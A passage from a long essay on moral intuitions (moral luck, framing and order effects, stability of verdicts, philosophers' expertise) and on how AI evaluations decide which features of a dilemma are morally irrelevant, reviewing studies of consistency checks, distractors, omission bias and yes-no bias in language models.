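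The same goes for the pole and the trapdoor. The designer should write that the man will die either way, that he can't resist, and that the trolley will certainly stop. She could also ask separately about the act and about Joe, so that people can express a low opinion of Joe without rating his act lower. The rule against violence is harder to neutralise. She can add that nobody will ever find out, which removes the damage to public trust, but Joe has still broken the rule, and anyone who thinks that breaking it is enough to make the act wrong will give the same answer.

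A story can stipulate that a push will certainly save five people. But a real user who tells an AI system he is certain of this is far more likely to be mistaken or lying than right, and his plan to shove somebody is good evidence of that. A system that stays wary of the push whatever the user claims might therefore fail the designer's test and still give better advice.

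## Do intuitions survive comparison, reflection and training?

Every debunking argument needs the premise that some feature of a case doesn't matter. Philosophers who already distrusted the verdict have usually supplied that premise, but the people who gave the verdict could supply it instead. Suppose one group reads only that Joe pushes the man with a pole, another reads only that he opens a trapdoor, and the pole group disapproves more. If people who read both stories rate the two acts alike, they have seen how the acts differ and don't think the difference matters. Someone who doubts the pole group's verdicts can then appeal to the respondents' own standards, without needing a moral theory.

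In separate evaluation, each person judges only one of two cases, which measures whether the feature affects people's judgments. In joint evaluation, each person judges both cases. This comes closer to measuring whether people would say the feature is relevant, although they are still judging particular acts rather than a principle.

### The same mistake, with and without a death

The best-studied example is moral luck, the idea that someone can deserve more blame because of something she didn't control. Two people drive home equally drunk, and one of them hits a child who stumbles into the road. Philosophers have often assumed that nearly everyone blames that driver more, and that nearly everyone also thinks people are responsible only for what they control. Those two views can't both be right, and some philosophers think this conflict threatens the whole project of a systematic ethics.

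Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested whether people have the first of these intuitions. In their main story, Anna fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to wait beside it, and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. When she comes back, he has drowned. Beth does the same and finds her son where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people read about either Anna or Beth. In a joint experiment, 95 people read about both and rated each mother. The table gives the difference between Anna's and Beth's ratings in standard deviations (d), and the share of people in the joint experiment who gave both mothers the same rating.

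| Judgment | Separate evaluation (d) | Joint evaluation (d) | Rated both mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she is | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible it was | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who read only one story judged Anna more harshly than Beth, though the difference in permissibility wasn't significant. Nearly nine in ten of those who read both thought the mothers had acted equally wrongly and were equally to blame, but more than a third still gave different ratings for punishment. The same pattern appeared with a story about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead. Among 320 people who read both a version in which three children die and a version in which nobody dies, 89% rated the conduct equally wrong and 83% equally blameworthy, but only 55% wanted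 equal punishment.

People also reject moral luck when researchers ask about it in general terms. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* reports that 90% of people polled disagreed with it as a principle, but luck still affected their verdicts on cases. Kneer and Machery found less of a conflict. For every judgment except punishment, more than three-quarters of people in the toymaker study rejected moral luck both in principle and in their verdicts on the two cases. Luck mostly affects people's verdicts when they have nothing to compare the case with.

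In a further experiment with 566 people, some read about Anna, whose son drowned, and others about Beth, whose son was fine. The two groups had much the same idea of what the mother knew and believed, but the average estimate of the chance of an accident was 59% among those who read about Anna and 47% among those who read about Beth. Those who read about Anna also agreed more strongly that she should have seen the danger. Kneer and Machery put this down to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely something was once it has happened. In the toymaker story, the outcome no longer had a significant effect on judgments of wrongness and blame after adjustment for the estimated risk and for how negligent people thought the toymaker was, but it still affected judgments of punishment.

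The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a debunking argument: philosophers shouldn't build theories on the intuition that Anna is worse if a bias produces it. But a drowning is also some evidence that the situation was dangerous, as Kneer and Machery acknowledge. A reader might have no idea how risky it is to leave a child by a bath and think every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely. By a standard rule of probability, she should then put the risk at two-thirds after hearing of one drowning and at one-third after hearing of one safe return. By that measure, a 12-point gap isn't obviously irrational. If she hears both stories and notices that the mothers did the same thing, she should pool the evidence and put the risk at one-half for both. So hindsight bias and sensible inference both predict that the gap will shrink in joint evaluation. On either explanation, most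 people don't think that the death itself makes Anna's conduct worse.

This is about as good as evidence from comparison gets, though participants in the joint experiments always read the unlucky story first, and nearly all research on moral luck has been done with Westerners.

### Footbridge first or switch first

Comparing the footbridge case with the switch case is less informative, because many ethicists think the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is a good reason to judge the cases differently. But the order in which someone reads the cases surely can't matter morally.

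Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, sent a questionnaire to academics in the United States, and 1,418 people with graduate degrees completed it. Everyone judged a switch case and one other case, in random order. In the other case, someone stops a runaway boxcar either by pushing a hiker in front of it or by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). These were the average ratings:

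| Case | When judged first | When judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Comparison moved the ratings towards each other, mostly by making people harsher about the switch. People who had just thought about pushing or dropping someone rated flipping the switch a full point worse, enough to move it from fairly good to slightly bad. People who had already approved of the switch rated pushing slightly less bad. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that consistency will lead people to accept pushing.

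The order also affected whether people treated the two acts as morally alike. When the switch came first, 24% gave the push and the switch the same rating, but when the push came first, 45% did. For the drop and the switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. A researcher testing whether the difference between these cases survives comparison would therefore get different results depending on which case came first.

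The researchers told a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. They were also less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% against 54%), and they judged pushing and dropping more harshly than the other participants. This fits badly with the idea that deliberation leads people away from deontological verdicts, although a minute of extra thought is only mild deliberation.

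At the end, everyone answered a general question: is harming one person to help several better, worse or the same if the harm is done in a personal, face-to-face way? About 60% said it was the same, and only 10% to 14% said it was worse. More than a quarter said it was better, perhaps because it seems more honest to face the victim. This gives some support to Greene's claim that people don't regard personal force as relevant, for which he cited no survey, although "personal, face-to-face" covers more than force. But philosophers' answers varied with the case they had read. Of those who had read about the drop, 32% said personal harm was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push.

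### Lives saved and lives lost

In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the group that read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain programme, under which 400 people would die.

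Hardly anyone would defend the view that wording matters morally, so the irrelevance premise is as secure here as it can be. We also need to know how large the effect is outside this famous example. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment asked for a moral judgment and used two wordings that described the same expected result. When different people read the two wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the estimate to 0.22.

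If opinions on a question follow a bell curve and people divide evenly overall, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other. An effect of 0.22 means about 54% and 46%. The 50-point gap in the disease problem is therefore much larger than is typical.

One objection is that the two wordings don't mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could suggest *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" could suggest at least 400 deaths. Someone who read them that way would have good reason to change her choice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who also tested problems of this kind, doubt that this explains their results. Their participants answered two such problems, one worded as lives saved and the other as deaths. The wording affected the second answer less, and that answer stayed closer to the first, though the sentences were just as ambiguous.

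### The same question a week later

People don't always give the same verdict on the same case, even when the wording is the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should kill that person. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

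About half of the ratings (49%) changed, and 14% crossed the scale's midpoint, from saying the agent should act to saying the agent shouldn't, or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they weren't just small shifts around the midpoint. Slightly more than half of the participants reversed themselves at least once.

People could have changed their minds for good reasons. To check this, the researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. A reasoned change should last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing one again. Those who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong can't rule out that some of the rest were careless clicks. Even so, a psychologist who sorts people into utilitarians and deontologists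 by a single dilemma would misclassify many of them.

Verdicts on the footbridge case were steadier than most. About 10% reversed, compared with 20% in a case like the switch, where someone diverts poisonous gas from five workers to one. The order of cases also affected verdicts on pushing much less than verdicts on the switch. So if instability is a reason to distrust a verdict, it counts more against the widespread approval of the switch than against the disapproval of pushing. These results don't quite vindicate the footbridge intuition, because a reflex can be steady and wrong, and moderate ratings cross the midpoint more easily than extreme ones.

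Instability also matters when training an AI system on public opinion. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that the usual methods for learning people's moral preferences nearly always survey them only once.

### Do philosophers do better?

When researchers find that irrelevant factors influence ordinary people's intuitions, some philosophers reply that trained people would do better. Similarly, mathematicians don't worry much if the public is bad at proofs. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe a modest version of this reply, in which philosophers have ordinary intuitions but are unusually good at telling which are sound.

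Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, along with other academics and members of the public. Everyone judged pairs of cases about means and side effects, actions and omissions, and moral luck. The order of the cases affected the judgments of all three groups about equally. It also affected which general principles the philosophers then endorsed. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them accepted the doctrine of double effect, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. This suggests that some philosophers adjusted the principle to suit the verdicts they had just given, rather than using it to check those verdicts.

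The 2015 study gave expertise a better chance to prevent order effects. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and the cases were famous, so an expert who read the first could anticipate the later ones. Philosophers still showed order effects of about the same size as other academics did. The wording of the disaster problems also affected both groups about equally. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the others. The samples were large enough to detect quite small differences between the groups.

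Philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley cases, or who said their opinions on them had been stable for some time, were also no less affected by the order of the cases than their colleagues. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when the switch came first and 56% when it came second, if anything a larger shift than among other philosophers. Unlike in 2012, order had no detectable effect on philosophers' acceptance of double effect (59% against 62%).

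Schwitzgebel and Cushman say these results surprised them, and they are still inclined to think that enough expertise must eventually help. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed their findings. The remaining defence is that doing philosophy is different from answering a questionnaire. A professor who spends a year on a paper will consider the cases in every order and hear from colleagues who disagree with her. The experiments can't show that her published view depends on which case she read first in graduate school, but they do show that her quick reaction to a case deserves no more trust than anyone else's, and philosophers often cite such reactions as evidence.

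### How unreliable is too unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has drawn a sceptical conclusion from effects like these. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument before criticising it. "Framing effects" here include effects of order as well as wording:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions aren't justified without support from other beliefs.
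2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and we ought to know it.
4. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions aren't justified without support from other beliefs.

He argues against intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any argument. He concludes only that the intuitions need support, not that they are false.

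Demaree-Cotton objects to the second premise. Our eyes also make mistakes, and we don't conclude that we are never justified in believing what we see. She argues that reliability depends on how likely a frame is to *determine* someone's belief, meaning that the person would have believed the opposite under the other frame. She estimates this from the difference between groups. In one experiment, a man lies to sell a faulty car, and people judge whether the lie is worse if the buyer is his friend than if she is a stranger. Depending on the order of the stories, 88% or 66% said it was worse to lie to the friend. From this 22-point difference, she estimates a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's answer and a 78% chance that it didn't. After surveying other experiments, she concludes that roughly 80% of intuitions would stay the same under a different frame, which is too many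 to call intuitions unreliable in general.

McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reply that a difference between groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer. They are right, since people can move in opposite directions and cancel out. If 88% say the friend's case is worse in one order and 66% say so in the other, at least 22% must be sensitive to the order, but as many as 46% could be (34% who say so only in one order and 12% only in the other). To find the actual share, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

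But if there is a right answer, someone whose answer depends on the frame is wrong under only one of the two frames, which helps Demaree-Cotton's side. If both frames are equally common, the order of the stories about the car therefore causes mistakes in 11% to 23% of answers. Sinnott-Armstrong has suggested that a belief isn't justified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%, well above these figures. The wording of the disease problem has a much larger effect. Between 50% and 94% of people must be sensitive to it, which implies mistakes in 25% to 47% of answers.

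So the sceptical argument works for some intuitions and fails for others, and an average over all of them settles little. Demaree-Cotton seems right that framing effects of ordinary size aren't enough to discredit moral intuition as a whole. But the effects of order, wording and the passage of time can add up, and how much error is tolerable also depends on the stakes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard. An error rate of 20% might be acceptable when discussing a white lie but would be alarming when deciding who gets a ventilator.

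### What comparison can hide

Joint evaluation isn't necessarily more thoughtful, because people who see two similar cases may want to look consistent, which can make them disregard a feature that matters. Anyone who has to rate Anna and Beth on adjacent scales can guess that the researchers are interested in the difference, and giving both the same number is the safe answer. This can't fully explain the results, because the same people were willing to recommend different punishments, but it may explain part of them. A desire for consistency probably also contributes to the order effects. Someone who has just condemned a push feels awkward about approving of the switch, even if the difference between means and side effect would justify approving of it.

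Comparison can also leave a bad feature in place. A slaveholder who compared two identical beatings, one of a free man and one of an enslaved man, might have said after long reflection that the beating of the free man was worse, because he thought the victims' status mattered. Joint evaluation shows what people endorse when they can see the difference between cases, and they can endorse something false. When people withdraw a distinction, their own judgment no longer supports it, but someone else might still have a good argument for keeping it.

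Many legal systems, for example, punish a completed crime more severely than a failed attempt, even if the attempt failed by pure luck. As Kneer and Machery note, most Western legal systems also punish reckless drivers more harshly if they hit somebody. Judges and jurors normally see only the case in front of them, so hindsight bias might influence them as it influenced the people who read only about Anna. But lawmakers compare cases all the time and have kept the distinction, perhaps for reasons that don't concern blame. Punishment also serves to deter people and to respond to victims, and a state may not want to imprison everyone whose carelessness could have killed.

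People's answers also separate blame from punishment to some extent, since comparing cases mostly removed the effect of luck on blame but left much of its effect on punishment. An AI system could therefore sensibly say that two equally drunk drivers are equally to blame, but that only the one who killed a child is likely to go to prison for years. It would be reasonable to treat the outcome as irrelevant when testing answers about blame, but wrong when testing answers about the sentence.

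## How do current AI tests decide that a feature is morally irrelevant?

A feature can be irrelevant to one question and relevant to another, as the outcome of drunk driving is. Most people who build moral tests for AI avoid such problems. They may change something that hardly anyone would defend as relevant, such as the name of an option, or change something that affects people's verdicts and measure whether it also affects the AI's. They very rarely argue that a disputed feature doesn't matter.

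### Rules that hold without an answer key

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose a way to evaluate an AI system when people can't grade its answers, either because it is better at the task than they are or because they disagree about the right answer. They look for a rule that the right answers to several questions must follow, whatever those answers are. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong. Invariance tests are the simplest case.

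In their legal example, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They made ten altered copies of each suspect, with the same personal details but a better or worse record. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. This directional test uses the rule that more crimes can't help a suspect. The researchers based the rule on legal common sense rather than logic, but they didn't need to argue for it because hardly anyone would defend the opposite.

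Testers can also safely treat many labels as morally irrelevant, since no moral theory makes the name of an option matter. Earlier researchers had presented models with moral dilemmas as a choice between "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming these "(A)" and "(B)" changed the answers, and concluded that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold.

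### Picnics and bad smells

Labelling was harder for Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, because they added whole stories. They took 30 short stories and 30 pictures from collections that psychologists use to study emotion, with a third of each pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They put a story or picture before a moral question and checked whether the model's answer changed.

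The idea came from situationism, the view in moral psychology that minor circumstances strongly affect how people act. In one of its best-known experiments, a pleasant smell made people more helpful. Shaw and colleagues wanted to know whether language models have similar weaknesses.

Shaw and colleagues decided themselves which stories were irrelevant. They threw out extreme stories, such as the death of a family member, because these could plausibly excuse someone from their usual duties. They also removed stories with a moral lesson, and pictures of people or animals. The label therefore rests on a moral judgment that a mild mood doesn't change what a person owes to others, though grief might. Few people would dispute this, but Shaw and colleagues concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual" and that they can't guarantee it for every purpose.

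Their questions came mainly from MoralChoice, a collection of short dilemmas that other researchers published in 2023. About half are easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and the rest are hard. On the easy ones, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the option that follows the moral rule.

Mood probably explains only a small part of that drop. Every kind of story made this model's answers worse, including the pleasant and neutral ones. Across all four models, the drop from unpleasant stories exceeded the drop from neutral ones by at most a little over 10 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from putting any story before the question. That is still a failure, since a story about getting ready for work is no more relevant than one about a bad smell, but distraction explains it better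 than a human-like tendency to be swayed by mood. Pictures changed scores by about one point at most.

The 30-point figure is also a poor guide to the systems most people use. Three of the four models were small, with three or four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For GPT-4.1, the only large model, most changes were not statistically significant. The clearest exception was on the easy dilemmas, where unpleasant stories made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow the rule.

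Shaw and colleagues also told the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances. This didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in some models. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect without removing it. In one reasoning transcript, after a story about a messy roommate, Qwen3-4B considered that the user might be in a bad mood and so might act differently. It was predicting what the user would do, and a bad mood is relevant to that. The story is irrelevant only to what the user *should* do, so some of the apparent bias may come from models answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

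### A dictionary and two experts

Kilov and colleagues reused the stories for a larger test, MORPH-1K. GPT-5.4 wrote its 1,000 cases, which range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of each case, then added a story, some irrelevant details or an unrelated chat conversation and checked whether the list stayed the same.

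GPT-5.4 also wrote the irrelevant details, which Kilov and colleagues checked with a dictionary that scores more than 3,000 words for their association with moral concerns such as harm and fairness. They accepted an edited case only if it had a lower ratio of moral to non-moral words than the original. They then asked for a harder edit, which added features that could matter in other circumstances but not in this one. Two experts read a sample of these edited cases and stopped after 30, because they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

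The dictionary check is weak because it can miss morally relevant details. "The man on the side track was her brother" contains hardly any morally loaded words, so adding it would lower the ratio, but many people would think it changes what she may do. The experts could catch such a sentence, but only in the cases they read. If one edited case in twenty contained a relevant detail, a sample of 30 would include none of them about a fifth of the time.

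Any mistakes of this kind probably made the models look worse than they are, because a relevant addition ought to change the list. The models still did well. The number of features usually changed, but the content stayed similar. To measure this, the researchers turned each feature into a vector, a long series of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the closest match in the other list. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Average scores ran from 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. As a baseline, lists from unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69.

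Scoring above that floor is a modest achievement, though. Suppose a model lists five features for a case, and after noise is added, four of them have a match of 0.95 while the closest match for the fifth is 0.50. The average is (4 × 0.95 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.86, as good as the best models' scores. If the fifth feature was the victim's lack of consent, the model has dropped something that could decide the case. Kilov and colleagues think that noise mainly affects the format of the lists, but accept that the changing counts could reflect moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect. They did show that it can detect large failures, since a much smaller model scored at or below the floor in several conditions.

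Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, collected labels more carefully, though for another purpose. They wanted to know whether a model judges a theft with the same internal parts as a rude remark or a risky shortcut. This required pairs of phrases in which one is better by a moral standard, and other pairs in which one is better by a standard of manners, prudence, taste or evidence. Five people rated 242 pairs without knowing which kind of standard the researchers had intended. Under a rule fixed in advance, the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five chose the intended phrase as better and recognised the intended kind of standard, which left 227 pairs. These labels record what kind of standard is at stake, not whether a detail matters in a given case. But a test designer could also ask blind raters whether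 a detail matters, and she could then use their stated judgments of relevance instead of her own opinion.

### Features that move people

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took the opposite approach to emotion. They started from 302 hard MoralChoice dilemmas, in each of which one option breaks a moral rule, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in up to three ways:

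- *Explicit benefit.* The story mentions the good that breaking the rule would do, for example that it would prevent a greater loss of life.
- *Vivid suffering.* The story describes the distress that breaking the rule would relieve, for example terrified screams.
- *Family ties.* The story replaces a stranger with someone close, so that a group of hostages becomes "your family".

Sauter and Schirmer call all three morally relevant because psychologists have shown that they alter people's judgments. That is a weak reason by itself, since personal force and a defendant's race also alter people's judgments.

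Some of the labels can be defended in other ways. Many people would cite whether the hostages are strangers or relatives as a reason. The vivid version is harder to classify. The researchers had GPT-4o keep the outcomes the same and change only what stands out, so a reader who already assumed that hostages are terrified learns nothing new from the screams. Another designer could use the same pair as an invariance test. Sauter and Schirmer don't directly conflict with Shaw and colleagues, though, because a bad smell earlier in the day has nothing to do with the people in the dilemma, whereas screams are at least evidence of how much the hostages are suffering.

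Sauter and Schirmer treated the form of the question as irrelevant. They asked each version in three formats and with the options in both orders, repeated each combination ten times, and averaged the 60 answers. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most responded more strongly to explicit benefits than to the other two changes.

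In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, people were 8 points more willing to break the rule when the story spelled out the benefit, 10 or 11 points more willing when it described the suffering, and 12 points more willing when it involved someone close. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma, so these figures measure how much these details affected people's answers. Some participants might have rejected the difference if they had compared the versions.

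Models that matched people's answers to the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to changes in the dilemmas as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the survey on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its answers shifted more like people's than the other models' did in response to explicit benefits and vivid suffering.

Sauter and Schirmer don't count a shift as an error or as a success. They leave open how much sensitivity is desirable and warn against treating human judgment as the ideal, partly because people's loyalty to their own group may be a bias. They also acknowledge that they had no control condition with irrelevant changes, which makes the size of the effects hard to interpret. Neutral stories affected Llama-3.2-3B, so it would be useful to know how much an extra clause about the weather would have shifted the answers of these 22 models.

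Sauter and Schirmer's study responds to a roadmap for evaluating moral competence that Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. Haas and colleagues call on researchers to address what they term moral multidimensionality, which Sauter and Schirmer explain as the idea that moral decisions are sensitive to a range of relevant factors, both moral and non-moral. Testing this requires a list of the factors that ought to count. The idea doesn't supply one, so Sauter and Schirmer took theirs from psychology.

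In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) transcribed 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and had two experts mark which features each contained. The features included personal force, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent benefits. The researchers then asked 25 people and a range of language models for a verdict on each dilemma. They measured sensitivity to a feature by subtracting the average approval of dilemmas without it from the average approval of dilemmas with it.

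Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 clearly shared people's usual aversion to personal force, and no model clearly shared their preference for harm as a side effect. These results cover models from 2023, and the method is rougher than Greene's, because the dilemmas with personal force also have different plots from the others. The study is useful here as an example of how test designers handle a disputed feature. Nie and colleagues didn't require models to ignore personal force or to respond to it. They reported "agreement" with people instead of "accuracy", because they didn't want to imply that more agreement is always better. People were more accepting of harm that also saves the agent, but Nie and colleagues suggested that we may want models to depart from this judgment and put others first, because models are lifeless.

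The same approach covers features that are much more troubling than personal force. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models' judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare with people's judgments. The features include age, gender, fitness, social status and whether the car has to change course. If people tend to spare the fit over the unfit, a model that ignores fitness will be rated less similar to them. The comparison usefully describes how models differ from people, but the size of the difference is not a measure of moral error.

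### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Test designers sometimes treat a disputed feature as irrelevant. The main example is the difference between acting and not acting. Psychologists use the term *omission bias* for the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. Many deontologists would object to the word "bias", since they think killing someone is worse than letting someone die.

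Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on omission bias, the tendency to favour inaction over action. Their first study, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did. A further study with 490 people found the same result, and also found that every model except GPT-4o leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could depend on whether the question was about acting or holding back. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researchers note that omission bias is common in people too, but that people's answers show no such yes–no bias.

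Only one of the two findings depends on a moral assumption. "Should I do it?" and "Should I refrain?" call for opposite answers, so a model that answers "no" to both is inconsistent, and no moral theory is needed to see this. But calling a preference for inaction a bias assumes that it doesn't matter morally whether a harm comes from an act or an omission.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, try to reduce the assumption by counting only a particular pattern of answers. In one of their cases, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying on the road in pain, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. The case has two versions:

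| Situation and question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting. Will you have the friend kill the deer? | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
| The friend is about to kill the deer. Will you stop the friend? | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and someone who thinks it should live answers "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count a model as showing omission bias only if it answers "no" to both, because it then accepts opposite outcomes.

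They built 218 such cases from the hard half of MoralChoice. An AI model wrote the two versions, and five AI personas answered them as a utilitarian, a Kantian deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist (who stresses relationships) and a contractualist (who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject). The researchers kept a case only if at least one persona consistently favoured each of the two outcomes. They used the personas only to find contested cases, not to supply correct answers.

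The share of double "no" answers ranged from 6% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% in the smaller of two Gemma models. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower share. These figures are for the cases that the personas selected, which were unusually contested. The eight models averaged 30% on those cases and about 12% on the others.

Lee and colleagues state that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better, but it still relies on the assumption that a judge should want the same outcome whatever would happen without her. This is hard to deny in the deer case, since the friend's readiness makes no difference to what is best for the animal, but easier to deny when people's lives are at stake. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it might refuse to start a killing that would save five people, and also refuse to stop such a killing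 once it is under way, because stopping it would doom the five. She would answer "no" twice and could explain why. A model's double "no" is therefore good evidence of a bias only if the model can't give such an explanation or doesn't apply it consistently.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* raises a related objection to removing biases from models, which is that someone has to decide which biases to keep. One possible criterion is how well a bias works in practice, but this requires agreement about what counts as success, and people don't agree about that in cases of killing and letting die.

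The tendency to answer "no" raises no such moral problem, but it is harder to measure than it seems, because a "no" to "Do you approve?" combines a negative verdict, the word "no" and that word's position among the options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these separately in 1.35 million trials, using 20 dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

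Let d be the probability that a model endorses a sacrifice when "yes" means endorsement ("Do you approve?") minus the probability that it does so when "no" means endorsement ("Do you oppose?"). A consistent model has d = 0. A model that always answers "no" has d = −1, because it never endorses the sacrifice when asked the first question and always endorses it when asked the second.

With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had d = −0.91 when "yes" came before "no". Huang's figures imply d = −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, measures the model's bias towards the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias towards whichever option comes last. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed almost no preference for a positive or negative verdict. So its bias was almost entirely towards a word and a position, and probably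 tells us very little about its moral outlook.

GPT-5.6-Luna, also with reasoning off, had the opposite problem. Its d was only −0.08, so a tester who only flipped the question would have found almost nothing wrong. But with neutral labels it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and this preference also appeared with other sets of labels.

Huang found that testers can avoid much of this by letting models state their decision in their own words and having another model classify it. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the results closely followed the models' ratings on numerical scales.

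### Passing without good judgment

GPT-5.6-Luna shows that a model can pass a consistency check and still have the fault the check is meant to find. Something similar can happen in the test of omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double "no" answers, but in 23% of cases it answered "yes" to both questions, choosing to intervene whatever was about to happen. That was more than any of the other seven models. Llama 3.1 70B gave more double "no" answers, 11%, but favoured the same outcome in both versions 84% of the time, compared with 71% for Gemini. Choosing between the two on omission bias alone would therefore have favoured the less consistent model. Lee and colleagues report all three rates for this reason, and note that prompts which reduced omission bias also tended to produce more double "yes" answers.

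A perfectly consistent model may still judge badly. One that always preferred the outcome with more suffering would favour the same outcome in both versions of every case, so it would have no omission bias and no bias towards action. The test by Fluri and colleagues checks whether adding crimes to a person's record makes a model more likely to grant them bail. It would not catch a program that ignored the record, such as one that granted bail to everyone born in an even-numbered year.

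Fluri and colleagues argue that breaking a rule shows something is wrong, but that passing simple checks doesn't justify absolute trust in a future model. Kilov and colleagues call invariance necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, and recommend occasional checks on the quality of the answers. Those checks require somebody to judge whether an answer is good, which invariance tests were meant to avoid.

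Directional tests, which check whether a model's answer shifts the right way when a morally relevant feature changes, can detect a model that gives the same answer in every case. But they require a feature whose relevance is undisputed. A designer who chooses vivid descriptions of suffering because they move people may reward a model for copying a human weakness.

"Necessary" is also accurate only if the test labels the feature correctly. Moral philosophers still disagree about whether causing a death is morally different from allowing one, so it is unsettled whether a model that treats them differently has failed.

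### Has anyone used a debunking argument?

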